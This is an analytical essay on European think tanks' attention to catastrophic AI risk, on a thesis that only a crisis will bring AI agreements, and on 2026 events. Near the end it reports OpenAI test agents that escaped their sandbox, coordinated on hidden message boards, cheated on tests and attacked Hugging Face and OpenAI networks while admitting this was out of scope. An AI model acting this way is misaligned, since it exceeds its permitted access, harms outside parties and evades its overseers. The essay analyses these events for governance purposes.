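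SWP also kept publishing on other subjects far from the war. RePEc, an index of research papers, lists six consecutive issues of the institute's briefing series from 2022. Two are about the war, one on negotiations and one on Russia's nuclear threats. The other four cover North Korea's nuclear weapons, Germany's position in the Indo-Pacific, French policy in Africa and European trade. This is a tiny sample, but it comes from the first year of the war, when the pressure on researchers was probably greatest.

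The Peace Research Institute Frankfurt (PRIF), which studies conflict and disarmament, has published better figures. Its researchers made 333 media contributions in 2024, according to PRIF's *Facts and Figures*. Of these, 42 were on the war in Ukraine and 38 on conflict in the Middle East, together about a quarter of the total. Radicalisation and extremism accounted for 43, slightly more than either. AI is not among the ten named topics, though some of the 105 contributions under "other" may have been about it. But the editorial in PRIF's *Jahresbericht 2024* describes how the wars in Ukraine and Gaza dominated the news and shaped the institute's own work.

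These numbers reflect what journalists asked about more than what researchers chose to study, and we cannot infer from either what PRIF would have done in peacetime. If an institute ignored AI risk in both 2019 and 2023, the war cannot be the whole explanation. To show that the war caused the neglect, we would need evidence that the institutes had been working on the subject before 2022 and stopped, or that they turned down such work because they were short of staff.

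The timing also counts against the war as an explanation. Chatham House was most interested in frontier risk in October 2023, twenty months into the war, and its interest had faded by the following June. The war continued throughout, so it could have kept attention low, but it cannot by itself explain why attention rose and fell, which the dates of the summits fit much better.

The war probably had more influence on which AI questions the institutes asked. In 2023 IISS published two studies by Simona Soare, one on software-defined defence and one on the digitalisation of defence in NATO and the EU, both listed in RUSI's *Dr Simona Soare*. Defence ministries watching drones and targeting software at work in Ukraine had an immediate use for such studies. *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment could reconfigure*, a Chatham House report from April (Bego, 2026), examined whether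 defence spending and the wish for technological independence might produce centres of AI development beyond the United States and China. The worsening security situation was a reason to write this report, which addressed who will own AI rather than whether anyone can control it.

Government money probably pushed in the same direction. RUSI's *Dr Tim Stevens* describes a project on "cyber statecraft" that RUSI runs with two universities, funded by a British research council and the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. SWP's digital researchers spent the summer of 2026 on cybersecurity in hospitals, liability for insecure software, and whether the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, which has Russia among its 57 members, has a future as a forum on cyberattacks. These are real problems that officials want answers to, so even an institute with time for digital policy would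 have had plenty to work on before it turned to loss of control over AI.

### Four barriers to an agreement

The last explanation is that researchers left catastrophic risk aside because their governments could do little about it. If so, we would expect to find that they wrote mainly about issues Europe could influence, and that institutes in countries with more power over AI paid more attention to catastrophic risk.

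Wilkinson and colleagues make the best case that governments lack the means in the second chapter of their paper. The paper argues that agreement may have to wait for a crisis, and this chapter explains why they do not expect one sooner. They begin with the rivalry between the United States and China. They see no incentive for Washington to restrain its companies by treaty, because it can regulate them at home whenever it wishes. Beijing cannot accept outside inspectors who would examine confidential model weights and training methods.

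The claim about Washington is too strong. American law can stop an American company from training a dangerous model, but stopping a Chinese company would take an agreement, so a president who feared an accident in Shenzhen would have good reason to negotiate even if he disliked regulation. The United States does not believe the danger is serious enough, and the paper's wording reflects this. It describes superintelligence as "an existential risk should the race be lost", so the danger in that passage is that a rival will win rather than that the machine will escape.

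They then turn to weak institutions. The UN cannot override its members, works by consensus and is losing funding, and the United States has left the World Health Organization and other bodies. They also find that the "Brussels effect", the tendency of EU rules to become global standards, has not yet appeared in AI. Negele and colleagues think it has, because most of the leading AI companies have signed the EU's code of practice. The two papers disagree less than they seem to, since the first is mainly about other governments copying EU laws and the second is mainly about companies adopting EU standards to avoid maintaining a different model for each market. Companies matter more for catastrophic risk, because if a Californian laboratory tests its models to European standards before selling them anywhere, it makes little difference whether Brazil passes the same law.

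The third barrier the chapter identifies is the gap between private and public resources. Chatham House's web page for the chapter cites an industry estimate that the largest cloud companies would invest $527 billion in 2026. The EU set aside about €1 billion to implement and enforce its AI Act, and Britain gave its AI Safety Institute £100 million over two years. According to the chapter, major laboratories spend more than £100 million in a week. That would be over £5 billion a year, so it can be true only of the biggest laboratories.

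These comparisons prove less than they seem to. An aviation authority can ground an aircraft even though it spends far less than Boeing or Airbus. The spending gap matters where a regulator has to buy the same things as the company, namely chips and engineers. Even there, a modest budget can achieve something. Britain's institute assessed 30 models in its first two years. The paper also says that governments lack the legal authority to compel disclosure. Most did, but the EU's AI Office already has that authority for the most capable models.

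The final barrier is disagreement about facts. Trust in governments, media and scientific bodies has fallen, and AI companies carry out most tests of their own models and have commercial reasons to hide what they find. The paper concludes that international agreements cannot proceed without a shared basic assessment of the risks. This is persuasive for a treaty that restricts model training, but less so for incident reporting or joint testing, because governments could agree to those in order to find out how large the risks are.

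### "Largely unaware"

The chapter, written by Chatham House staff, contains one sentence that bears directly on foreign-policy institutes. It appears in the section on weak institutions and says that the diplomatic channels and foreign-policy platforms that would have to negotiate agreements on AI "remain largely unaware of AI's implications". This is close to self-criticism, since Chatham House is itself a prominent foreign-policy institute.

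The chapter describes no survey of diplomats to support the sentence, and some evidence counts against it. By 2026 diplomats had negotiated four summit declarations and a new UN scientific panel on AI. Negele and colleagues found dedicated AI units in the British Foreign Office and expertise in the German one. The sentence may mean that diplomats know AI is important but have not thought about what it would mean for their own subjects, such as deterrence or alliances, if machines could do most of what people do. That more modest claim is quite plausible.

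It also fits awkwardly with the rest of the paper. Wilkinson and colleagues open by saying that AI governance has failed "not due to a lack of foresight". But if negotiators are largely unaware of what AI implies, and if, as the chapter also says, people still poorly understand the consequences of failure, then a lack of foresight must be at least part of the problem. The difference matters in practice because governments and institutes can train diplomats quite cheaply, whereas a government cannot end the rivalry between the United States and China.

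### What European governments know

Negele and colleagues studied government awareness more systematically in their AGI study, first published in December 2025 and reissued in May 2026. Most of the eleven authors work at RAND's centre for AI and security or at the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels. Others come from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Cambridge and the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, which specialises in machine learning. Few papers from Europe's established institutes had both policy researchers and computer scientists as authors.

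They carried out a narrative review, searching for and assessing relevant work without the fixed selection rules of a systematic review. Between July and November 2025 they repeated the search until new sources added little, and ended with about 300. They divided preparedness into three parts: whether governments understand what is happening at the frontier, whether Europe has the resources to compete or bargain, and whether its strategies are coherent.

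The core review covers only publications in English. That matters little for AGI forecasts but could matter a good deal for assessing what German or French officials know, because they write to one another in their own languages. Some of the evidence on Britain comes from an unnamed government source, including an estimate that at least 300 people in the science department and its AI institute work on AI policy and on following AI developments.

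With those caveats, the review finds that continental governments have limited strategic awareness of frontier AI. The EU's AI Office started with €46 million, less than half of what Britain gave its institute, although the Office has more legal power and a much larger territory to cover. It has no mandate for defence or national security, which remain with the member states. France's institute does cover national security, but it is a consortium of existing bodies, and critics fear rivalry between them. Germany had no equivalent when the review was completed, though it has reportedly set one up since.

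According to the paper, this gap should be easier to close than Europe's other weaknesses in AI because it depends less on missing talent than on political will. If so, a lack of means is a poor explanation for the lack of attention. Neither governments nor institute researchers need their own frontier laboratory to find out what frontier models can do.

### A continent without frontier laboratories

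Europe is a weak producer of AI. Negele and colleagues count three notable European models in 2024, against 40 from the United States and 15 from China. Their European count leaves out Google DeepMind, which is based in London but belongs to an American company. The EU had nearly 5 per cent of the world's computing power for AI, China 14 per cent and the United States about 75 per cent. Negele and colleagues put the best model from Mistral, the leading French developer, 6 to 12 months behind the frontier in 2025. In June of that year OpenAI was earning revenue at a rate of $10 billion a year, while Mistral expected $60 million for all of 2025.

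Europe's main source of leverage is ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. The Dutch government could in theory refuse to let ASML service machines in Taiwan until Washington agreed to some safety rule, but the threat would probably hurt Europe first, because ASML relies on an American division for its lasers and Europe relies on America for its defence. Access to the EU's market of 440 million people is more usable leverage, since American companies need customers abroad to pay for increasingly expensive training, but the EU would have to resist American trade pressure.

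Researchers at ECFR, Carnegie Europe and RUSI all studied their countries' dependence on foreign AI, and they had good reason to. If an ally can switch off the model that a country's hospitals use, the country has an urgent problem whether or not the model could ever escape human control.

The second prediction, that attention follows influence, holds up less well. Britain has DeepMind and a strong testing institute, and its foreign-policy institutes published a good deal on frontier models. But Greminger, in Geneva, adopted the extinction warning more openly than any other head of an established institute, and Switzerland has no frontier developer. The Centre for Future Generations, in Brussels, also took loss of control seriously. A country that cannot build or stop a dangerous model may have all the more reason to warn the countries that can, much as small island states do about climate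 change. Dependence seems to have influenced what European researchers recommended more than whether they thought the danger worth discussing.

### A view from Berlin

Fox and Leicht (2025) wrote in *Warum Deutschland ein AI Security Institute braucht*, a document in the German parliament's lobby register, that the leading AI nations had begun a race and that Germany was not even in the stadium. They said this race was "aktuell kein Gegenstand der deutschen Politik" (currently not a subject of German politics). In their view, politicians used the term AI and phrases such as "key technology", but said nothing that matched AI's importance for national security.

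Philip Fox and Anton Leicht worked for KIRA, a think tank on advanced AI, and first published the text on 17 March 2025 in a specialist briefing from the newspaper Tagesspiegel. They wanted Germany to found an AI security institute with a budget of about €60 million a year, close to what they said Britain planned to spend. The institute would track new developments, advise the government and study threats that AI makes possible. They proposed making it a state-owned company instead of an ordinary agency so that it could pay enough to attract good researchers.

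Fox and Leicht are campaigning for a new institute, so they have an interest in describing a gap, and they offer no count of speeches or parliamentary debates. "Not a subject" is an exaggeration if AI units already existed in the chancellery and several ministries. But they do give one easily checked piece of evidence. In 2024 Germany, nine other countries and the EU jointly recommended that states create AI safety institutes. A year later, Germany and Italy were the only signatories outside the international network of those institutes.

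The day after the article appeared, the Bundestag voted to loosen Germany's constitutional limit on borrowing, mainly for defence. The vote illustrates what occupied German politicians that spring. But a country about to borrow hundreds of billions of euros could have afforded €60 million, so the war explains the lack of attention in Berlin better than it explains the lack of money.

Even Fox and Leicht did not base their case on extinction. They wanted the institute to work only on national security, and warned that Germany might otherwise have to rely on America or Britain to share their findings. A German researcher who took their article as a summary of the whole AI safety debate would have concluded that the debate was about rivalry, misuse and access to information.

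### Did American institutes differ?

In September 2025 RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, published *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of five essays. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) disagree on almost everything important, which makes the collection more useful than a joint statement would have been. No comparable collection from an established European institute has turned up.

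Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, argues that the period before AGI arrives is the most dangerous, because governments do not know how close their rivals are and may miscalculate. She therefore thinks a faster and more open race could be safer. Miles Brundage, a former policy adviser at OpenAI, thinks speed itself is dangerous, because companies that are racing cut corners on safety. I think Brundage's argument is stronger. Kreps's depends on the race being both fast and open, but a company or government that is trying to win has good reason to hide its progress.

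James Fearon, who studies the causes of war, doubts that AGI would let a country disarm a nuclear rival. Nobody could test such an attack in advance, and the defender could use decoys or move its weapons at random. He is more worried that AGI would help small groups make biological or chemical weapons. Karl Mueller of RAND replies, in effect, that leaders' beliefs matter more than the truth. A government that wrongly feared a disarming attack might bomb its rival's data centres to prevent one. He suggests that countries protect their AI facilities, threaten retaliation, or reassure their rivals by sharing information or technology.

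Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that military and civilian AI are so alike that arms-control inspectors would need access to a country's most valuable secrets. They therefore propose that leading states and companies form a "cartel" to make military systems recognisably different, for instance through watermarks or separate hardware. This could help to prevent war between states, but it would do little about loss of control, since a civilian model could escape as easily as a military one.

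The whole collection has the same limitation. The editors' introduction has a heading on "the problem of control", but the text under it discusses how governments can deter attacks on one another's AI projects. Brundage discusses catastrophic accidents, and Fearon discusses misuse. Otherwise the contributors treat AGI as a problem of deterrence, miscalculation and arms control, much as European researchers treated frontier risk as a problem of cyberattacks and dependence. The Americans took the possibility of AGI much more seriously than the Europeans did, but most did not share the worry behind the 2023 statement.

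RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI says it has run hundreds of simulations for officials, executives and academics. In the exercises described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), participants advise a simulated national security adviser during an acute crisis that is also a sign of larger changes to come. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to model the race to AGI and finds that shared risks, including misaligned AI, could give both sides a reason to cooperate. The acknowledgements in RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* name a dozen people, most or all of them from the AGI centre. By comparison, Chatham House's digital programme has seven roles for everything from disinformation to digital identity systems.

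RAND is much larger than any of the European institutes, and donors who worry about AI fund part of this work, so it may not be typical even of American institutes. CSIS in Washington, for example, treated the Bletchley summit largely as a matter of cybersecurity and competition with China. Still, the comparison with RAND weakens the explanations based on expertise and the war in Ukraine. The United States was also arming Ukraine while preparing for a possible war over Taiwan, and RAND studied those conflicts without neglecting AGI. Most contributors to its collection are scholars of war and diplomacy, not computer scientists, and most came from outside RAND.

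European institutes could have done something similar on a small scale. The 2024 Chatham House collection by Krasodomski and colleagues had nine contributors besides its editor, compared with six for RAND and Perry World House. Chatham House had the contacts and the budget for a collection on AGI, but it asked its contributors a different question.

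## Can a crisis bring the agreement that warnings did not?

By early 2026 Chatham House's researchers expected little from warnings or summits. In February, *Do AI summits work?* predicted that the New Delhi summit would "likely fall short" of a meaningful agreement because it was "too crowded a platform". A month later Wilkinson and colleagues argued in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* that governments might not accept binding international rules until after a damaging AI crisis. They think rivalry and weak institutions rule out such an agreement for now, so they want states and companies to prepare for the crisis and have the rules ready.

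They do not hope for a disaster, and they call their approach "explicitly second-best". Besides loss of control, the triggers they consider include AI failures that freeze financial markets, an autonomous weapon that misidentifies its target and starts a war, and a pathogen that a small group designs with AI's help. They do not take sides between people who want rules to prevent extinction and people who want to protect national industries. That makes the argument easier to accept, but they never ask whether rules adopted after a banking collapse would do anything about an AI system that escapes human control.

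### How a crisis could break the deadlock

In ordinary times, many parties can block an international rule. A finance ministry can object to the cost, a legislature can refuse to ratify, and a company can threaten to move abroad. They face few consequences for doing so because the harm is still hypothetical.

Wilkinson and colleagues argue that a crisis makes agreement easier. Once the harm is visible, a leader who blocks action risks being blamed for the next disaster. Leaders also have to make decisions within days that would otherwise take years. For a while, people defer to whoever seems able to stop the damage, such as a central bank, which can then act without waiting for everyone who would normally have a say. Political scientists call such shocks "focusing events". The opportunity is short because attention moves on and the old interests regain their influence.

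For a crisis to bring lasting agreement, leaders need to present it as a common threat instead of one company's accident, and somebody with accepted authority has to take charge. They must already have a law, forum or emergency procedure to act through, because crises speed up existing institutions but rarely create new ones. Enough of the important players must also still want the new rules once the emergency is over.

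### What three crises produced

Wilkinson and colleagues chose three crises that governments handled in different ways. The response to the financial crisis of 2007–08, which wiped out more than $2 trillion in assets, had the best result. Central banks and finance ministries already had emergency powers and met in the G20 and the Financial Stability Forum. They also understood how one bank's failure brings down another, so they did not have to argue about the cause.

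Afterwards, governments made the G20 their main economic forum and turned the Financial Stability Forum into a stronger Financial Stability Board. Banking supervisors agreed Basel III, rules on how much capital banks must hold, and regulators began to score the world's largest banks. A bank that scores above a set threshold automatically faces closer supervision and must hold more capital. Poorer countries also suffered from the crisis but had little say in these reforms.

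Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that a crisis is most productive when it hurts all the major powers alike. Their claim that every major economy faced bank failures is too strong. China's banks came through largely intact and the country suffered mainly through its exports, yet it still cooperated. Basel III is also not a treaty, which is a more serious problem for the thesis. Supervisors agree the standards, and each country decides how to put them into law. So even the most successful of the three cases did not produce a binding international agreement, although common standards that most large economies follow would be a great improvement on what exists for AI.

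WannaCry was malicious software that locked people's files and demanded a ransom. In May 2017 it infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It hit over a third of the trusts that run health services in England and cost the National Health Service £92 million. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. An independent researcher stopped the spread by buying a web address.

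Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was new, but people trusted its expertise, and it worked with companies largely through informal contacts. The government then centralised its handling of cyber emergencies. Much less happened internationally, because no institution had the authority to act. States reaffirmed that they should not attack hospitals and other essential services, but they had already agreed those norms in 2015. The shock did not change behaviour much either. About six weeks later, NotPetya, an attack that Britain and the United States blamed on the Russian military, spread around the world through the same software flaw.

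COVID-19 did far more harm than either but led to less. The official death toll is over 7 million, and estimates of excess deaths run from 19 to 36 million. The World Health Organization declared an international emergency in January 2020 but could not make governments follow its advice. Countries competed for vaccines and argued about where the virus came from, and many citizens distrusted the experts. Governments have since adopted a Pandemic Agreement, but its guidance on sharing vaccines and paying for preparation is missing or non-binding.

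By contrast, the 2003 SARS outbreak killed fewer than 800 people, and within two years governments had rewritten the binding international health rules. The death toll is evidently a poor predictor of how much governments will agree afterwards.

Wilkinson and colleagues infer that the most useful crisis for reaching agreement would have an obvious cause, hurt all the major powers equally, and fall in a field with trusted experts and working institutions. Loss of control of an AI system, the crisis that worried the signatories of the 2023 statement, would probably meet few of these conditions. In that respect it looks more like COVID-19 than a bank run. Engineers might argue for months about why the system behaved as it did, other countries would blame the country that built it, and AI researchers already disagree about whether such an event is possible.

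### Preparing the rules in advance

If crises mainly speed up what already exists, governments should write the rules before they need them. In 2016 they agreed to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, gases used to cool refrigerators, in the Kigali Amendment to the ozone treaty. They moved quickly because a full draft had been ready for years. Wilkinson and colleagues want similar drafts for AI, written in modules so that negotiators can choose the parts that suit a biological attack or a financial collapse. The drafts would include red lines, which are risks that states agree in advance not to accept. Crossing one, for instance by using AI to design a biological weapon, would trigger an agreed procedure, such as reporting the threat.

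They want states to settle the main obligations, and the general form of enforcement, while the draft is still dormant, but states that could do that would hardly be deadlocked. Nuclear safety offers a way around this problem. In 1984 and 1985 the IAEA published voluntary guidelines on helping other countries in a nuclear emergency and on warning them of a release of radiation. After the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, negotiators used the guidelines to produce two binding conventions within five months. A non-binding text can therefore save years of drafting later.

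AI safety institutes would get a formal role in emergencies. Governments would define in advance which events trigger special powers, such as demanding a company's data quickly or temporarily restricting a system, and courts would supervise their use. Teams of experts from several institutes would help diagnose an incident, as medical teams do in an epidemic. Wilkinson and colleagues would begin with allies, who already share intelligence. That is practical, but it leaves out China, whose companies may well be involved in a crisis.

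They also want developers to build in two safety devices. A "circuit breaker" interrupts a model when it begins to produce something dangerous, such as the missing step in a plan for a chemical attack. A "kill switch" stops the whole system. Both make sense for models that run on the developer's own computers, but they help little once a thief has copied the weights. A kill switch may also fail against a system that can undermine human control.

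Wilkinson and colleagues also want back-channels for AI, similar to the hotline Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis. They want companies, which hold most of the information about their models' failures, to open emergency lines to governments. Companies could pool their reports anonymously where competition makes them reluctant to share them. Most of these measures would be worth having even if the thesis is wrong, because a government can use a hotline or a trained response team without waiting for a treaty.

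### Do agreements need a crisis?

Wilkinson and colleagues include a clear failure among their three cases, so they did not select only successes. But all three cases are crises, and studying only crises cannot show that agreement is close to impossible without one. To show that, they would also have to study agreements and check what preceded them.

Their own Kigali example did not follow a sudden disaster, and neither did the 1975 conference at Asilomar in California, where scientists discussed how to handle new DNA technologies safely. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* credits Asilomar with keeping that research from advancing faster than knowledge of its risks, but adds that commercial rivals rarely restrain themselves as scientific rivals can. Asilomar is therefore a weak precedent for AI companies. Kigali is a better one because it restrained a large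 industry, though that industry had substitutes to sell.

Chernobyl is the best example of binding rules after a crisis, but Wilkinson and colleagues mention it only briefly. It also contradicts their condition that the harm should fall equally on the major powers, because the accident devastated parts of the Soviet Union and did almost no damage in the United States. Equal harm may have mattered less because the conventions that followed required so little. A government with a duty to warn its neighbours has to do almost nothing until it has an accident. After a comparable AI disaster, I expect states would agree on notification fairly readily, but on limits to training only with great difficulty.

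### If the first crisis is irreversible

The thesis holds only if governments survive the crisis and can act on its lessons. An AI system that permanently escaped human control might leave nobody able to use the draft treaty. Wilkinson and colleagues list loss of control alongside market failures and do not distinguish recoverable crises from unrecoverable ones.

They could reply that smaller failures will probably come first. This is plausible, and the events of 2026 partly support it, but people may draw the wrong lesson from smaller failures. WannaCry had a cheap and easy remedy, and many officials would find a similar AI incident reassuring. A more capable system might also hide its early failures.

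Even after a crisis that does only limited damage, new rules may come too slowly. Supervisors completed Basel III in 2017, nine years after Lehman Brothers collapsed, and countries took several more to apply it. Banks in 2017 worked much as they had in 2008, whereas AI models may change completely in two years. Preparing for a crisis is a reasonable plan for misuse and limited accidents, but governments need to act before a disaster that can happen only once, even if Wilkinson and colleagues think they are unlikely to do so.

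### A common danger or a rival to blame

A crisis could also set governments against each other. Wilkinson and colleagues cite the attacks of 11 September 2001 as a shock that led to closer cooperation on security and on tracking money. The attacks also led to wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. In 1945 the world saw what an atomic bomb could do, and an arms race followed.

If a Chinese model disabled American hospitals, Washington would probably ask whether Beijing had ordered an attack before asking how to make models safer. According to Nathan Sears's theory, fear of the rival would outweigh concern about the common danger unless the two governments already had reason to believe each other.

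Wilkinson and colleagues take this danger seriously, and their back-channels are a sensible answer to it. They also propose joint attribution, in which several countries investigate an incident and announce together who or what caused it. This could bring countries together or leave them divided. In the case they cite, Britain and the EU jointly accused Russia of a cyberattack, which united the accusers but gave Moscow no reason to cooperate. An investigation that included American and Chinese experts would be more useful but much harder to arrange.

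The Cuban missile crisis is a more hopeful precedent, because it suggests that a near miss can bring agreement if it frightens the leaders who can make one. Kennedy and Khrushchev were both frightened by how close they came to war. Although nobody used a nuclear weapon, within a year the two superpowers had installed a hotline and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests.

### The incidents of 2026

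On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, announced that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into its infrastructure. A few days later OpenAI said the agents were its own, according to Hendrix's *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance* (2026).

OpenAI had been testing the agents internally, in an environment that should have kept them off the internet. Two non-profit groups, METR and Redwood Research, later examined some of the records. CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* reports their findings that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a hidden message board, and that about 700 took part in the attack. The agents seem to have been looking for ways to cheat on their tests. OpenAI had mistakenly given some of them an impossible task, according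 to the Greek outlet Newsbeast's *Πράκτορες τεχνητής νοημοσύνης της OpenAI συντονίστηκαν μόνοι τους*. Many agents acknowledged in their messages that the attack was outside the scope of the test, and nearly all of those agents joined in anyway.

OpenAI's technical report later revealed that agents had also attacked the company's own networks. Outside researchers found that other OpenAI agents had been using a little-known German wiki since May and had left about 18,000 messages there. Anthropic and Meta said that their models had reached outside networks during tests, though these incidents seem to have been smaller. Newsbeast mentions a similar case at Moonshot AI, a Chinese company.

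These were real failures of control outside the laboratory, and they are evidence for the tendency that Yoshua Bengio's team had treated as one of the conditions for losing control. But people regained control, and the known damage fell mainly on a few companies. Steve Kelly and two colleagues at an American security institute evidently did not think the crisis had come yet, since they called their article on that September's US–China summit *Before the first AI crisis*.

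People disagreed about how to describe the incident. According to Hendrix, OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident", which many observers took as an attempt to blame the AI for decisions that executives and engineers had made. The neuroscientist Anil Seth objected to the phrase "going rogue" because it "makes the challenge of control much harder than it already is" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). His concern was partly about responsibility, since people who see the agents as independent may stop asking who built and released them. I think he is right about responsibility, but the agents still took steps that nobody had ordered, and a description that omitted this would also mislead.

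The investigation strongly supports the proposal for sharing information. METR and Redwood had access to limited records for six days. They could not assess the attack on OpenAI's own networks because it fell outside the period for which the company gave them data. An institute with a legal mandate for emergencies could have asked for the remaining data.

### Pauses, an accord and a hotline

The companies reacted first. In August OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, and Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training and testing. Work resumed after new safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026). The article adds that such pauses tend to be short because a company that stops alone falls behind, even though everyone gains if all the companies slow down. The August safeguards were not enough. In late September, the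 Press Trust of India reported, OpenAI paused training again after another agent got round its internet restrictions.

That month Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and told the BBC that, at the current rate of progress, there was "a strong chance that we could all die in the immediate future". Days later Dario Amodei, who runs the company, proposed slowing the industry down. He hoped to gain a year or two for research on making models behave as intended. Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported him.

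The two governments that mattered most, America's and China's, did not support Amodei's proposal. Trump said that America was ahead of China and that he wanted it to stay ahead. Beijing dismissed the proposal as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. Beijing had some grounds for suspicion. Amodei wrote in the same essay that a Chinese lead in AI would pose a grave danger to the world, and his plan included strict limits on exports of AI chips. A Chinese official could reasonably have read it as a plan for America to slow down only after making sure that China could not catch up.

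On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed an accord at the White House on internal controls and outside auditors, the Associated Press reported. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, whereas the emergency powers that Wilkinson and colleagues proposed would let a government demand data from a company that did not want to share it.

The diplomatic result was closer to what they had recommended. On 25 September the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China and a channel for reporting incidents. The Chinese government confirmed both the next day but called the subject "AI". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the next exchange was due by November. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) pointed out in *Before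 the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI.

Before the two presidents met again in Shenzhen, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue was meant for the governments to share good practice on testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and alert each other to serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. At the meeting on 19 November, Xi told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", in the words of the Chinese state agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

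Bessent said afterwards that both leaders had agreed no major military operation should begin without a human involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. The agreement would not have prevented the July intrusion, because it began in a company's test and involved no armed force. Competition continued alongside the talks. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, and Bessent insisted that American laboratories must keep their lead, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

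It is hard to tell how much of this the incidents caused. Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024, without an AI crisis to prompt them, that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Xi called for international cooperation on AI on 17 July 2026, before OpenAI had admitted its part in the intrusion. The incidents did not lead to limits on anyone's models, but they probably helped to produce the reporting channel, since they showed both governments what they might need to report.

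This fits the thesis but does not confirm it. A small crisis led to a small agreement, but we still do not know whether a large crisis would lead to a large agreement or to a fight. Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council in Washington, held much the same view as Wilkinson and colleagues about military AI. He told VOA that fatal mistakes will keep happening "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider", and urged governments to work out beforehand how such errors could start or prolong a war.

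Warnings continued. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people. In response, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

### Did the institutes change their minds?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, writing for RUSI, had expected an incident to increase attention to AI risk, and one did so at Chatham House. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026), published in June, used past cyber crises to argue that middle powers are stronger together. In late July, Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) began with the dispute between Washington and Beijing over whose models other countries should use, then added that the most important news of the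 week "was about what a model did".

Alex Krasodomski, who co-wrote the March paper, responded to Amodei's essay in *Is AI really getting out of control?* (Krasodomski, 2026). He wanted governments to take the warning seriously without letting it become cover for entrenching American laboratories or escalating the rivalry with Beijing. Shorouk News, an Egyptian newspaper, gives a detailed account of his reasoning in *باحث بريطاني*. Amodei had described a path to disaster through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems train other AI systems and progress could accelerate until the systems were developing themselves beyond human oversight. Krasodomski thought it unclear whether this alone would produce models that threaten human control, but AI had advanced so fast in a few years that he considered it reckless to rule the possibility out.

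Krasodomski also cited sceptics. The founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had dismissed a claim that an AI model might disable the whole internet within a year, calling it a thought experiment presented as an evidence-based warning. Krasodomski complained that the media had mostly reported the near-term threat to humanity without much challenge. He did not want that threat to distract from spying, cyberattacks and the disruption of work, which he regarded as certain. He saw no solution without some agreement between the United States and China.

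This is a clear change of emphasis. In October 2025 Krasodomski chose not to ask a panel whether it agreed with Eliezer Yudkowsky about extinction. The March paper took no position on which risks justified new rules, but in September he took a cautious one.

In October, Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) returned to the idea that Britain should help middle powers cooperate. In December, Krasodomski's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argued that Britain should use its G20 presidency to secure global guardrails against loss of control. Of the Chatham House staff texts found, this is the first whose main recommendation depends on that risk, so it counts as adoption.

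We did not search for comments by RUSI, IISS, ECFR or SWP on these incidents, so we cannot say whether their researchers also changed their positions. Thomas Greminger of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy did not need to change his, because he had spoken at the launch of the proposed compact on extreme AI risk ten days before Hugging Face announced the intrusion.

Krasodomski's choice of the G20 fits the March paper well, since governments also turned to it in 2008. The G20 includes both the United States and China and is much smaller than the New Delhi summit. But he and his colleagues had written in March that binding coordination was nearly impossible without a crisis, and the July intrusion was a mild crisis by their standards. He now says that Britain needs support from both Washington and Beijing. Trump said in Shenzhen in November that the United States opposes "any form of globalist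 regulation" of superintelligence.
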